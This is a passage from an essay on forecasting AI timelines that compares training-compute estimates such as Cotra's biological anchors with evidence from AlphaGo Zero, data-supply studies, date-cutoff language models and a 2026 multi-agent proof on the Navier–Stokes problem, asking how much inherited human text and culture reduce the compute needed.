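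If he is right, children inherit knowledge that has already been selected and put in an order for learning. Schoolchildren meet fractions before algebra, and their textbooks leave out nearly everything that earlier mathematicians tried. Text from the internet has no such order. Some of the compute used to train on it may be needed only because the text is so badly arranged, in which case better selection would reduce the compute needed even with the same learning algorithm.

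Cotra told Filan about a related argument for the lifetime anchor. Some people expected that a model given a well-designed course resembling a human upbringing could learn the basics quickly, and from then on learn more efficiently than gradient descent allows. She gave their judgment some weight but wasn't persuaded, because every existing model took much longer than a person to learn the same task.

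### Moving toward childhood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's method in a 2021 essay. He thought the compute needed for AGI lies between the amount used by evolution and the amount used in a childhood, and falls toward the childhood figure as methods improve. But he saw no way to derive a date from this. He argued that people may be able to predict that AGI will arrive eventually, but that they very rarely predict the timing of a new technology until it is about two years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the long debate that followed.

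In one comparison, he used electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when 20 watts becomes affordable. Computers use power differently, so we can infer little from the brain's consumption about what a machine will need. He thought the same applies to computation.

He also objected to treating Cotra's distribution as a cautious upper bound. If researchers can expect new methods that need less compute, a forecast based on current methods will predictably be too late, so the forecaster should already predict an earlier date. Cotra did include gradual improvement by assuming that the evolution figure would halve every two years, from 1e41 FLOP in 2020 to about 1e36 by 2100. But she kept the relative weights of the hypotheses nearly fixed. She told Filan that one way to represent breakthroughs would be to raise the lifetime hypothesis's weight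 from 5% in 2020 to, say, 50% in 2080. She left this out because she would have had to make up how the weight changed over time and didn't think breakthroughs were a major factor.

Yudkowsky doesn't treat inherited text separately in his argument. It could count as one of the better methods, since a developer who has it can skip a lot of search. His range shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and because the endpoints are 17 orders of magnitude apart, the direction alone isn't much help in forecasting.

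Steven Byrnes gave text a specific role in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, which people could understand but haven't discovered. On that assumption, he gave a better than 25% chance that within ten years of the discovery, developers would be routinely training transformative models for less than $10 million each.

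Byrnes rejected the thousandfold penalty that Cotra had added to the lifetime anchor. Cotra had argued partly that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replied that the conversion from synapses to FLOP already includes this inefficiency. A computer that performs 1e15 FLOP/s might use 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying this by another 1,000 for inefficiency would give 200 megawatts and count the same disadvantage twice. Cotra's other main reason, that existing models need too much data, wouldn't apply to an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain.

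He even expected the right multiplier to be below one, because a programmer who understands what a group of neurons does can often get the same result more directly. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons produce a steady rhythm by sending a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer can simulate every neuron or calculate a sine wave with one line of code.

Byrnes expected books, YouTube videos and virtual reality to supply most of a model's training experience. A robot that had to handle real objects and talk to people for tens of thousands of hours would take years to train, however fast its processor. A model can go through recordings as fast as its hardware allows, then practise briefly in the physical world at the end. He expected this to work because people who have spent their lives in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he thought the reverse would also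 be true. Learning from cultural material therefore shortens training considerably without adding to his compute estimate.

This treats the inheritance the way the lifetime anchor does. His estimate would have to rise if recordings can't replace a teacher's corrections.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes compared the compute needed to train a mind with the compute needed to run it. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky had put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes thought this figure was extrapolated from language models, but he had no good explanation for the gap.

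Carl Shulman suggested one explanation for the gap. A network as large as the human brain might ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. A million years of brain activity would be about 3e28 FLOP, or 30,000 lifetimes. Byrnes thought this might explain part of the gap, but doubted that it explains most of it. If Shulman is right, culture partly makes up for short lives, because it lets people use the results of far more experience than they could have themselves.

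Byrnes also argued that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a human-level mind, a tenth of the rate used in the lifetime anchor. Twenty years at that rate is only 6e22 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took. On his view, developers already have enough text and compute, and lack only the algorithm. A large language model that falls short of AGI doesn't count against his estimate, since it uses a different algorithm, so the estimate is hard to test before someone finds the right algorithm.

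### Two levels of learning

David Roodman, an economist who worked with Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, objected to how she combined the anchors in her draft report (*Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, 2021). He thought her hypotheses were all estimates of one quantity, so a forecaster should look for the value that best reconciles them. If two equally uncertain estimates were centred on 1e27 and 1e41 FLOP, this approach would put the answer near 1e34, even if that value were unlikely under both estimates. Cotra's weighted average would keep two separate peaks.

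Several readers disagreed in the discussion under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* because they saw the anchors as competing hypotheses about which kind of system will work first. If one scenario involves a small, efficient learner and another involves a rerun of evolution, a value halfway between them may describe neither. This seems the better reading of Cotra's report, since she gave each hypothesis a probability of being right.

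Roodman instead proposed a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, one network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers try different designs and settings, much as genes vary under evolution. Each complete lower-level training run counts as one upper-level step.

Culture doesn't fit either of Roodman's levels. Teaching doesn't change students' genes, and it saves them from having to repeat everything their teacher and her predecessors tried. A model of human learning would need to store knowledge that outlives each learner. AI developers keep such knowledge in datasets, which they can reuse after they replace an AI model. If Roodman's upper level included improvements to the data as well as to the design, it could represent at least part of cultural inheritance.

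Filan also asked Cotra whether the evolution anchor matches nativism, the view that much of the mind is inborn, and the lifetime anchor matches the view that the mind begins as a blank slate. Cotra thought the match was imperfect, because people might be born with few specific ideas but an excellent way of learning that evolution took a long time to find. In that case, evidence that adults learned most of what they know wouldn't mean that a developer would need only as much compute as the lifetime anchor estimates.

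Neither of them brought up culture, but the same would hold if adults learned most of what they know from other people.

### Imitating human writers

Cotra, Byrnes and Roodman all start from a brain, but *The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, starts from human text. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model to write long passages that readers can't distinguish from human work. A model that could do this for a whole scientific paper could probably do much of the intellectual work that goes into one.

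The estimate depends on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors fall as its training grows. DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann published a well-known one in 2022:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B and E are constants estimated from real models. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because it can't predict exactly which word a person will write next. The other two terms add up to the excess error, which falls as the model and its dataset grow.

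With DeepMind's constants and the best split of compute between model size (N) and training data (D), the excess error at 1e25 FLOP is about 0.155 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Each tenfold increase in compute reduces this error by about 30%.

The excess error determines how long a model can pass for a person. Suppose a perfect judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. Every token then gives the judge, on average, 0.155 nats of evidence about which of them wrote the passage. To be confident at odds of ten to one, the judge needs ln(10), or 2.3 nats:

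2.3 nats ÷ 0.155 nats per token ≈ 15 tokens

This judge would thus recognize text from a model trained with 1e25 FLOP as machine-written within about a sentence. To fool the judge for ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the excess error, which takes about three million times as much compute.

Real readers are much worse than the perfect judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a slowdown, the number of times more text that a human judge needs. The result is extremely sensitive to it. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, DeepMind's constants give:

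| Text a human judge needs, compared with a perfect judge | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 3e43 |
| 10 times as much | 8e36 |
| 100 times as much | 3e30 |

The top figure is above the evolution anchor and the bottom one is below Cotra's short-horizon median. The method avoids estimating how much computation a brain does or how many worms ever lived, but it doesn't narrow the range unless someone can measure the slowdown well.

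The result is an upper bound because AGI doesn't require perfect imitation. A model that proved new theorems in a style no mathematician would use would fail the judge's test but be just as useful. Imitation can also be harder than the work itself. A published proof omits the drafts and failed attempts behind it, so a model that wrote the proof token by token, without notes, would have to do all that thinking while predicting the text. A model that could write drafts first might need less training.

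Inherited text matters most in this method because it is the target. The method has no separate term for earlier generations' thinking, but some of that thinking affects how hard the text is to predict. A model has to know a good deal of physics to continue a physics paper convincingly. It can learn most of that from older papers, though training on them takes compute. If the paper reports something new, older papers aren't enough, and a judge who can check the result will notice if it is wrong.

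### From anchors to trends

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used the anchors in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a small share of human work to doing all of it. He simulated an economy in which AI gradually takes over research on chips and algorithms, and that research produces better AI. He assumed, based on Cotra's report, that training a system able to do all human work would take 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

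Davidson's model reduces the anchors to this single number, which lies between Cotra's medians for medium and long horizons. He didn't add anything for inherited text, so his model accounts for it only as well as her horizon lengths do. Astral Codex Ten found that both forecasters predicted spending and chip prices well but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

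Text may also affect how long a takeoff lasts. Models tend to become useful first in work that people have documented thoroughly, such as programming. If jobs that depend on unrecorded skills are automated much later, the gap between automating some work and all of it will be wider. Davidson treated the size of this gap as one of his most important inputs, but he didn't derive it from how well people have documented each job.

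The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies mainly on trends in what AI can do. In 2025 it published forecasts alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, and that December it released a new version, the AI Futures Model. Both use a measure developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called a time horizon, describes what a finished model can do, unlike Cotra's horizon length, which is how long it takes for a model to get feedback during training.

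The AI Futures Model relates the time horizon for programming tasks to effective compute. One of its most important settings is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Going from one hour to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 11 doublings. If every doubling needs the same amount of progress, the total is 11 times what the first doubling needs. If each needs 10% less than the last, the total is about 7 times, and if each needs 10% more, it is more than 18 times. A forecaster using this model therefore has to estimate how the difficulty changes instead of deciding whether training resembles evolution or a childhood.

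The measured trend already includes the benefit of inherited text, because its models were first trained mostly on human writing. This is an advantage over the anchors, because forecasters don't have to estimate how much culture contributes. But they can't tell from the trend how much of the progress came from text and how much from better algorithms, more compute or practice on tasks. If one of these runs short, past growth may not predict future growth well.

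### The supply of text

Human text is the most obvious resource that could run short. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available for training and compared it with Cotra's median of 22 trillion data points. The estimate was much too low for the text developers could obtain, since Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Another reader had expected researchers to find ways around the shortage and doubted it would still seem so pressing in 2025.

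In Epoch AI's *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, and earlier if companies trained smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run.

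The limit on text also limits how much compute developers can use efficiently. Hoffmann's group found that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 1.5e13 parameters × 3e14 tokens ≈ 3e28 FLOP

This is 30,000 times the lifetime anchor but about 1/300 of Cotra's short-horizon median. If all the experience in her 22 trillion data points, at 32 seconds each, were reading, it would come to about 2e15 tokens, seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text. Even training with 3e30 FLOP, the lowest estimate for imitating a scientific paper, would require about ten times that stock.

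Developers can spend more than 3e28 FLOP on the same text by training a larger model than is compute-optimal, but each additional operation improves the model less. They can also add video, audio and private documents, or pay people to write new text and correct the model's output. A forecast that AGI will require much more than 3e28 FLOP has to assume that most of the extra training will use something other than humanity's existing written record.

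## What happens when machines do without inherited human data?

If inherited knowledge saves computation, a machine without it should need more. The board game Go comes closest to a clean test, because DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without records of human play.

### Learning Go with and without human games

The earlier program, AlphaGo, first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals (DeepMind, 2017). One network learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict who would win. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

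Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it taught itself. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked on its own. The program then adjusted the network to choose such moves directly and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

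In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it won all 100 games it played against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. This network played better than Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours. By their account, training without human examples took only a few more hours and produced a much stronger player in the end.

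The network trained on human games was at a disadvantage because it only imitated them and never practised by playing itself. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same algorithm and design as Zero, but it also used human games and some hand-chosen features of the board, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. The match doesn't show whether the human games or the hand-chosen features held Master back, but Zero clearly didn't need inherited human data to surpass it.

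Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals study, but later played previously unknown variations more often. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but Zero learned them only late in its training.

### What the games cost

A rough estimate of Zero's computation needs two more numbers. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, and a network like the one in the three-day run, with 20 blocks of layers and 256 filters per layer, takes about 1.7e10 FLOP to evaluate a position. Then:

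4.9e6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 1.7e10 FLOP ≈ 3e22 FLOP

The 40-day run used a network twice as deep. If it searched equally hard before each move, it took about 3e23 FLOP.

Almost all of this went into producing the games. To learn from them, the program adjusted its network 700,000 times, using 2,048 positions each time. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it:

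7e5 × 2,048 positions × 3 × 1.7e10 FLOP ≈ 7e19 FLOP

Generating the games therefore took about 400 times as much computation as learning from them. If DeepMind had already had a record of games this good, it could have avoided most of this computation. Human games were much less valuable because people don't play that well. A network could learn from them with little computation, but it soon lost to a network that had generated its own games.

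The computation behind human Go knowledge is much harder to estimate. Silver and colleagues write that people built it up from millions of games over thousands of years. Five million games, each with two players thinking for an hour, would come to:

5e6 games × 2 players × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 4e25 FLOP

That is probably far too low for such an old and popular game. Suppose instead that 100 million people have each played for 1,000 hours, which is a guess:

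1e8 people × 3.6e6 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 4e29 FLOP

| What is counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Zero learning from its games, three-day run | 7e19 |
| Zero's whole three-day run | 3e22 |
| Zero's whole 40-day run | 3e23 |
| One human lifetime | 1e24 |
| Human players, five million games | 4e25 |
| Human players, 100 million people for 1,000 hours each | 4e29 |

The 40-day run used between a hundredth and a millionth of the human total. If we count only the part of the brain's activity that concerns the game, say 1%, the low human estimate roughly equals the 40-day run, but the high one is still 10,000 times as large.

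If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, the three-day run equals about a year of one player's brain activity, and the 40-day run about ten years. A professional may well study for longer than that, with teachers and books. So in Go, recreating and then surpassing the culture took about as much computation as one person uses to absorb it. Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate could change this comparison by a factor of a hundred either way, but the compute used to create the culture would still be a poor estimate of the compute needed to replace it. Human players repeated or lost much of each other's work, while each version of AlphaGo Zero's network started from what the last one had learned.

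### Why Go is a favourable case

The rules of Go are exact and fit on a page, a computer can apply them with very little computation, and every game ends with a definite winner. A learner that plays against itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games are never far too hard or too easy for it. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing hour-long games nonstop would need about 560 years to play that many.

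The search for a safe cassava recipe had none of these advantages. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with AlphaZero, but both games also have exact rules and clear results.

Zero learned without records of human games, but it still depended on human culture. People invented its type of network, its method of searching ahead and its training procedure, and they chose the game. Zero's 3e22 FLOP doesn't include the thinking behind these.

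### Rewards without demonstrations

Some language models also learn to solve problems without human examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in 2025 with R1-Zero. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following the required format, but did not show it how to reason through the problems. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

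Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started from a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. That model had learned the notation, the standard theorems and many worked solutions, and it could already solve some of the problems. Otherwise it would have earned almost no rewards to learn from, as happened with Karpathy's early program for web pages.

This kind of training removes human demonstrations of solutions, but it still starts from a model trained on human text. We can therefore use R1-Zero to measure how much a model gains from practice, but not to estimate how much more compute it would need without that text.

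It is unclear what a language model without inherited human data would practise on. The rules of Go exist independently of any games people have played, but the rules of English come from how people use it. A group of programs might invent a useful language of their own, but they would have no way to work out English or understand a problem written in it.

### Models that stop at a date

When removing all human text from a model's training isn't possible, researchers can still leave out recent text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. This took about 2e22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of compute. Because the two models differ only in their training text, comparing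 them is one of the few direct tests of the value of inherited text.

The modern twin scored higher on average on standard tests. Some of this gap was unfair to the older model, since many questions concern things nobody knew in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap in knowledge shrank by about half. The two models were similar on basic language and number skills. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap comes partly from the range of subjects in old books and newspapers, and partly from errors in the digital copies.

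Copying errors in training text can greatly reduce a model's performance. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Lewis and Laland found that the value of culture depends heavily on accurate copying, and the same seems to be true of the text used to train a model.

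Levine and colleagues then tested models of this kind on Python, a modern programming language that their training text couldn't have included. They showed the models a few short programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than modern ones. They improved slowly as the training compute grew, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is far from inventing computer science, but it suggests the model grasped that decoding reverses encoding.

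It is still unknown whether such a model could reach a later discovery. Levine and colleagues propose tests with Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results on any of these. They did run a test much easier than invention, measuring how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

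Another model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text that covers the immediate background to special relativity but not the theory itself. It has 3.29 billion parameters, and its training used about 8e20 FLOP and about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, including some work by the physicists Max Planck and Hendrik Lorentz.

If it can't find special relativity, that will be weak evidence about the value of culture. Einstein was 26 in 1905, and at 1e15 FLOP/s his brain had done about 8e23 FLOP, a thousand times as much. The pre-1931 model is closer, at about 2% of a lifetime. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters:

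6 × 5e10 parameters × 1e12 tokens = 3e23 FLOP

That is still below the lifetime anchor, even without Cotra's allowance for machine inefficiency. A larger run could repeat the text or add practice, but for now the supply of old writing limits how strong a test can be.

A success, such as a model appearing to discover relativity, would need careful checking, because later knowledge gets into the training text through misdated documents and modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The pre-1931 model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also introduced some modern influence when they trained it to chat, because they used current Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

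### Generations of machine learners

Machines can also build up a small culture of their own. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared programs that learn over several generations with programs that get the same total experience in one lifetime. For example, if five generations get 1,000 steps of practice each, the single learner gets 5,000.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the learner had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In the second, it had to visit goals in the right order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. The third was a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the learner had to find a short route through a set of cities with some or all of their positions hidden.

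Each new learner shared its surroundings with the best learner of the previous generation. It could watch this predecessor all the time at first, then less and less, until it was on its own. Cook and colleagues gave no reward for copying, so a learner gained from imitation only if doing so led to a better score. Learners could also improve on what they saw.

In one version of the experiment, each generation started with a new, randomly initialized network and received a full course of training. On the digit task, one round of passing on knowledge produced a learner that beat one trained alone for five times as long as a single generation. On the route task, doing so took two generations, and later ones added little. On the grid, the generations also outperformed a lone learner with the same total training time.

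In the other version, the network's parameters stayed fixed and only its short-term memory changed. Learning over generations also beat learning in one lifetime in this version. The evidence is weaker for the route task, because Cook and colleagues compared the generations only with a lone learner designed for a short lifetime. They left out the one designed for the longer lifetime because it made so little progress.

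They attribute much of the lone learner's trouble to primacy bias, a tendency to settle too early on habits formed from the first experiences. A new network starts without those habits and has access to the best of what its predecessor found. Resetting the last two layers of a lone learner's network also improved its performance, and combining resets with generations worked best. So part of the benefit of generations comes from forgetting. These results suggest that some of the learning that dies with an animal may be better lost, whereas Pope's account treats that loss as waste.

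To prepare learners for the memory version, Cook and colleagues had them watch a demonstrator that could see the whole problem but made deliberate errors. Learners relied on copying and explored too little if the demonstrator made too few errors, and never learned to copy if it made too many. The best generations of learners eventually did better on the digit task than the demonstrators they had trained with. These results lend some support to Henrich's worry about a uniform population of AIs that copy each other perfectly.

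The comparison matches experience but leaves out some of the computation that generational learning uses. The predecessor needs computation to keep acting while the newcomer watches. Each generation can also contain several learners, of which only the best becomes a teacher, and the experience of the rest isn't counted. The results support the idea that passing on knowledge can work better than extending a single lifetime, but the uncounted computation and the simplicity of the tasks make it unwise to infer a general saving, such as fivefold.

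Cook and colleagues mention earlier work in which populations of language models pass knowledge to each other in words. By September 2026, OpenAI had language-model agents communicating on a far larger scale.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can verify.

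OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and several easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pick out the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

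The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years

This is probably somewhat high, because many of the agents joined partway through. Together they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much text as 9,000 people would produce by writing 1,000 words a day for 30 years.

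Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the public rates for the GPT-6 Astra model to price the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote across all problems at $15 million. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

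Converting this to FLOP takes a guess about the size of the model. If it uses a trillion parameters for each token it writes, at two operations per parameter:

2 × 1e12 parameters × 1.3e11 tokens ≈ 3e23 FLOP

The agents also had to read papers, each other's messages and their own earlier notes, which might multiply the total by ten. A brain would do about 3e24 FLOP in 100 years. By either estimate, the search took at most about one to three human lifetimes of computation, compared with 1e35 FLOP for everyone who has ever lived.

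### What the agents inherited

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which already contained much of the route to their result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces that route to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most others in the field were looking for singularities with computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to find them by analysis alone in a 2021 dissertation supervised by Córdoba. Their method stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that produces a singularity. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force on the fluid was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to build a similar cascade with a smooth force.

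Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The $6.5 million paid for the last part of a route that people had spent years finding, so it is a poor estimate of what the whole discovery took.

OpenAI may also have benefited from more recent work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year extending the same method with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. In August they solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex contributed.

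OpenAI credits the two with solving that Euler problem first. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication or accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and says the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

Even by OpenAI's own account, the agents started because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where word that a flaw exists can be enough for others to find it. Knowing that a problem's solution is within reach is valuable inherited knowledge, because people can direct their effort where it is likely to succeed. Earlier mathematicians didn't have that knowledge. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had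 a singularity.

Counting only the compute used for one success also leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI tried all the open prize problems, then moved its agents to the one that looked most promising. Work on the other problems used 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI reported no solutions to them apart from the Euler result. A fair average would include those attempts and some share of the compute used to train the model.

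Mathematics is a good field for machines to add to culture, much as Go is a good one for them to recreate it. Proofs require no laboratory work, and a second model finished checking this proof in 17 hours.

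## What has the growth of training compute since 2020 shown about the two anchors?

When Cotra wrote her report in 2020, GPT-3 had taken about 3e23 FLOP to train, which is a third of the lifetime anchor. The largest runs now take hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation, so we have some evidence about what happens when developers pass the lower anchor. They are still far from being able to reach the evolution anchor.

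### From a third of a lifetime to 900

Epoch AI lists two game-playing programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, seems to have been the first clearly above 1e24, with about 2.6e24. GPT-4 followed in 2023 with about 2.1e25, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 1e26 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

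The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of late 2026 is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The New York Times has a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays it: GPT-1 took 18 quintillion calculations in 2018, and Astra took nearly an octillion, or 50 million times as many:

1.8e19 × 5e7 = 9e26 FLOP

Some of these numbers are rough. When a developer doesn't publish enough details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between the anchors.

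| Model | Year | Training compute, in FLOP | Lifetimes of brain activity | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 | 3e23 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.6e24 | 3 | 2e25 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 20 | 6e26 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 40 | 3e27 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 500 | 1e29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9e26 | 900 | 7e29 |

Astra's 9e26 FLOP is just under Cotra's first adjusted figure for the lifetime anchor, 1e27, and about a tenth of the 1e28 she reached after ruling out the lowest-compute runs. It is 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra's estimate of 1e25 FLOP/s for all animals implies that they performed as much computation as Astra's total every 90 seconds of evolution.

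Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 1e41 FLOP in another 20 years, but the trend is unlikely to last that long. The record for training compute roughly doubled in the 19 months between Grok-3 and Astra. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that most companies could attempt a run of the largest size only by tying up their chips for months and linking several data centres, and that they had found cheaper ways to improve a model after pretraining. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

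### Counting in 2020 algorithms

The near match between Astra's compute and Cotra's 1e27 is misleading. Her requirement, as Epoch AI notes, is for the algorithms of 2020, so we have to convert Astra's training to effective compute before comparing the two. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. For Astra, six years of this gives:

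9e26 × 3^6 ≈ 7e29 effective FLOP

By this measure, the largest runs passed Cotra's 1e27 in about 2024 and her 1e28 in about 2025. Her short-horizon median, 1e31, is only about 15 times Astra's total.

The conversion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improved. At the 30% a year that Cotra expected, Astra's run would be equivalent to only 4e27 FLOP. The largest run would then fall between her two adjusted figures, and 2026 would be the year to test them. If algorithms had improved fourfold a year, Astra's run would be equivalent to 4e30 FLOP.

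If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a task that took 1e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms should take about 1.4e24 in 2026. Six years of progress would then have cancelled nearly all of Cotra's thousandfold allowance for the inefficiency of machines. But nobody has produced AGI with one or two lifetimes of computation, so either 1e27 was too low or the threefold rate doesn't apply to whatever is still missing. Researchers estimate such rates from how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on some test falls, and an ability that the test doesn't cover may have improved much more slowly. Some of the measured improvement may also come from better choice of training text, which would be an improvement more in how machines inherit culture than in how they learn.

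Effective compute is a poor measure of progress toward the evolution anchor, because a more efficient way to train language models doesn't reduce the compute needed for a search like natural selection. With the gradual improvement that Cotra allowed for, the anchor would still be about 1e40 FLOP in 2026.

### Why the forecast came out late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames the lateness of Cotra's forecast on growth rates. She and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. The difference compounds quickly:

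3.6^6 ≈ 2,200

10.7^6 ≈ 1.5 million

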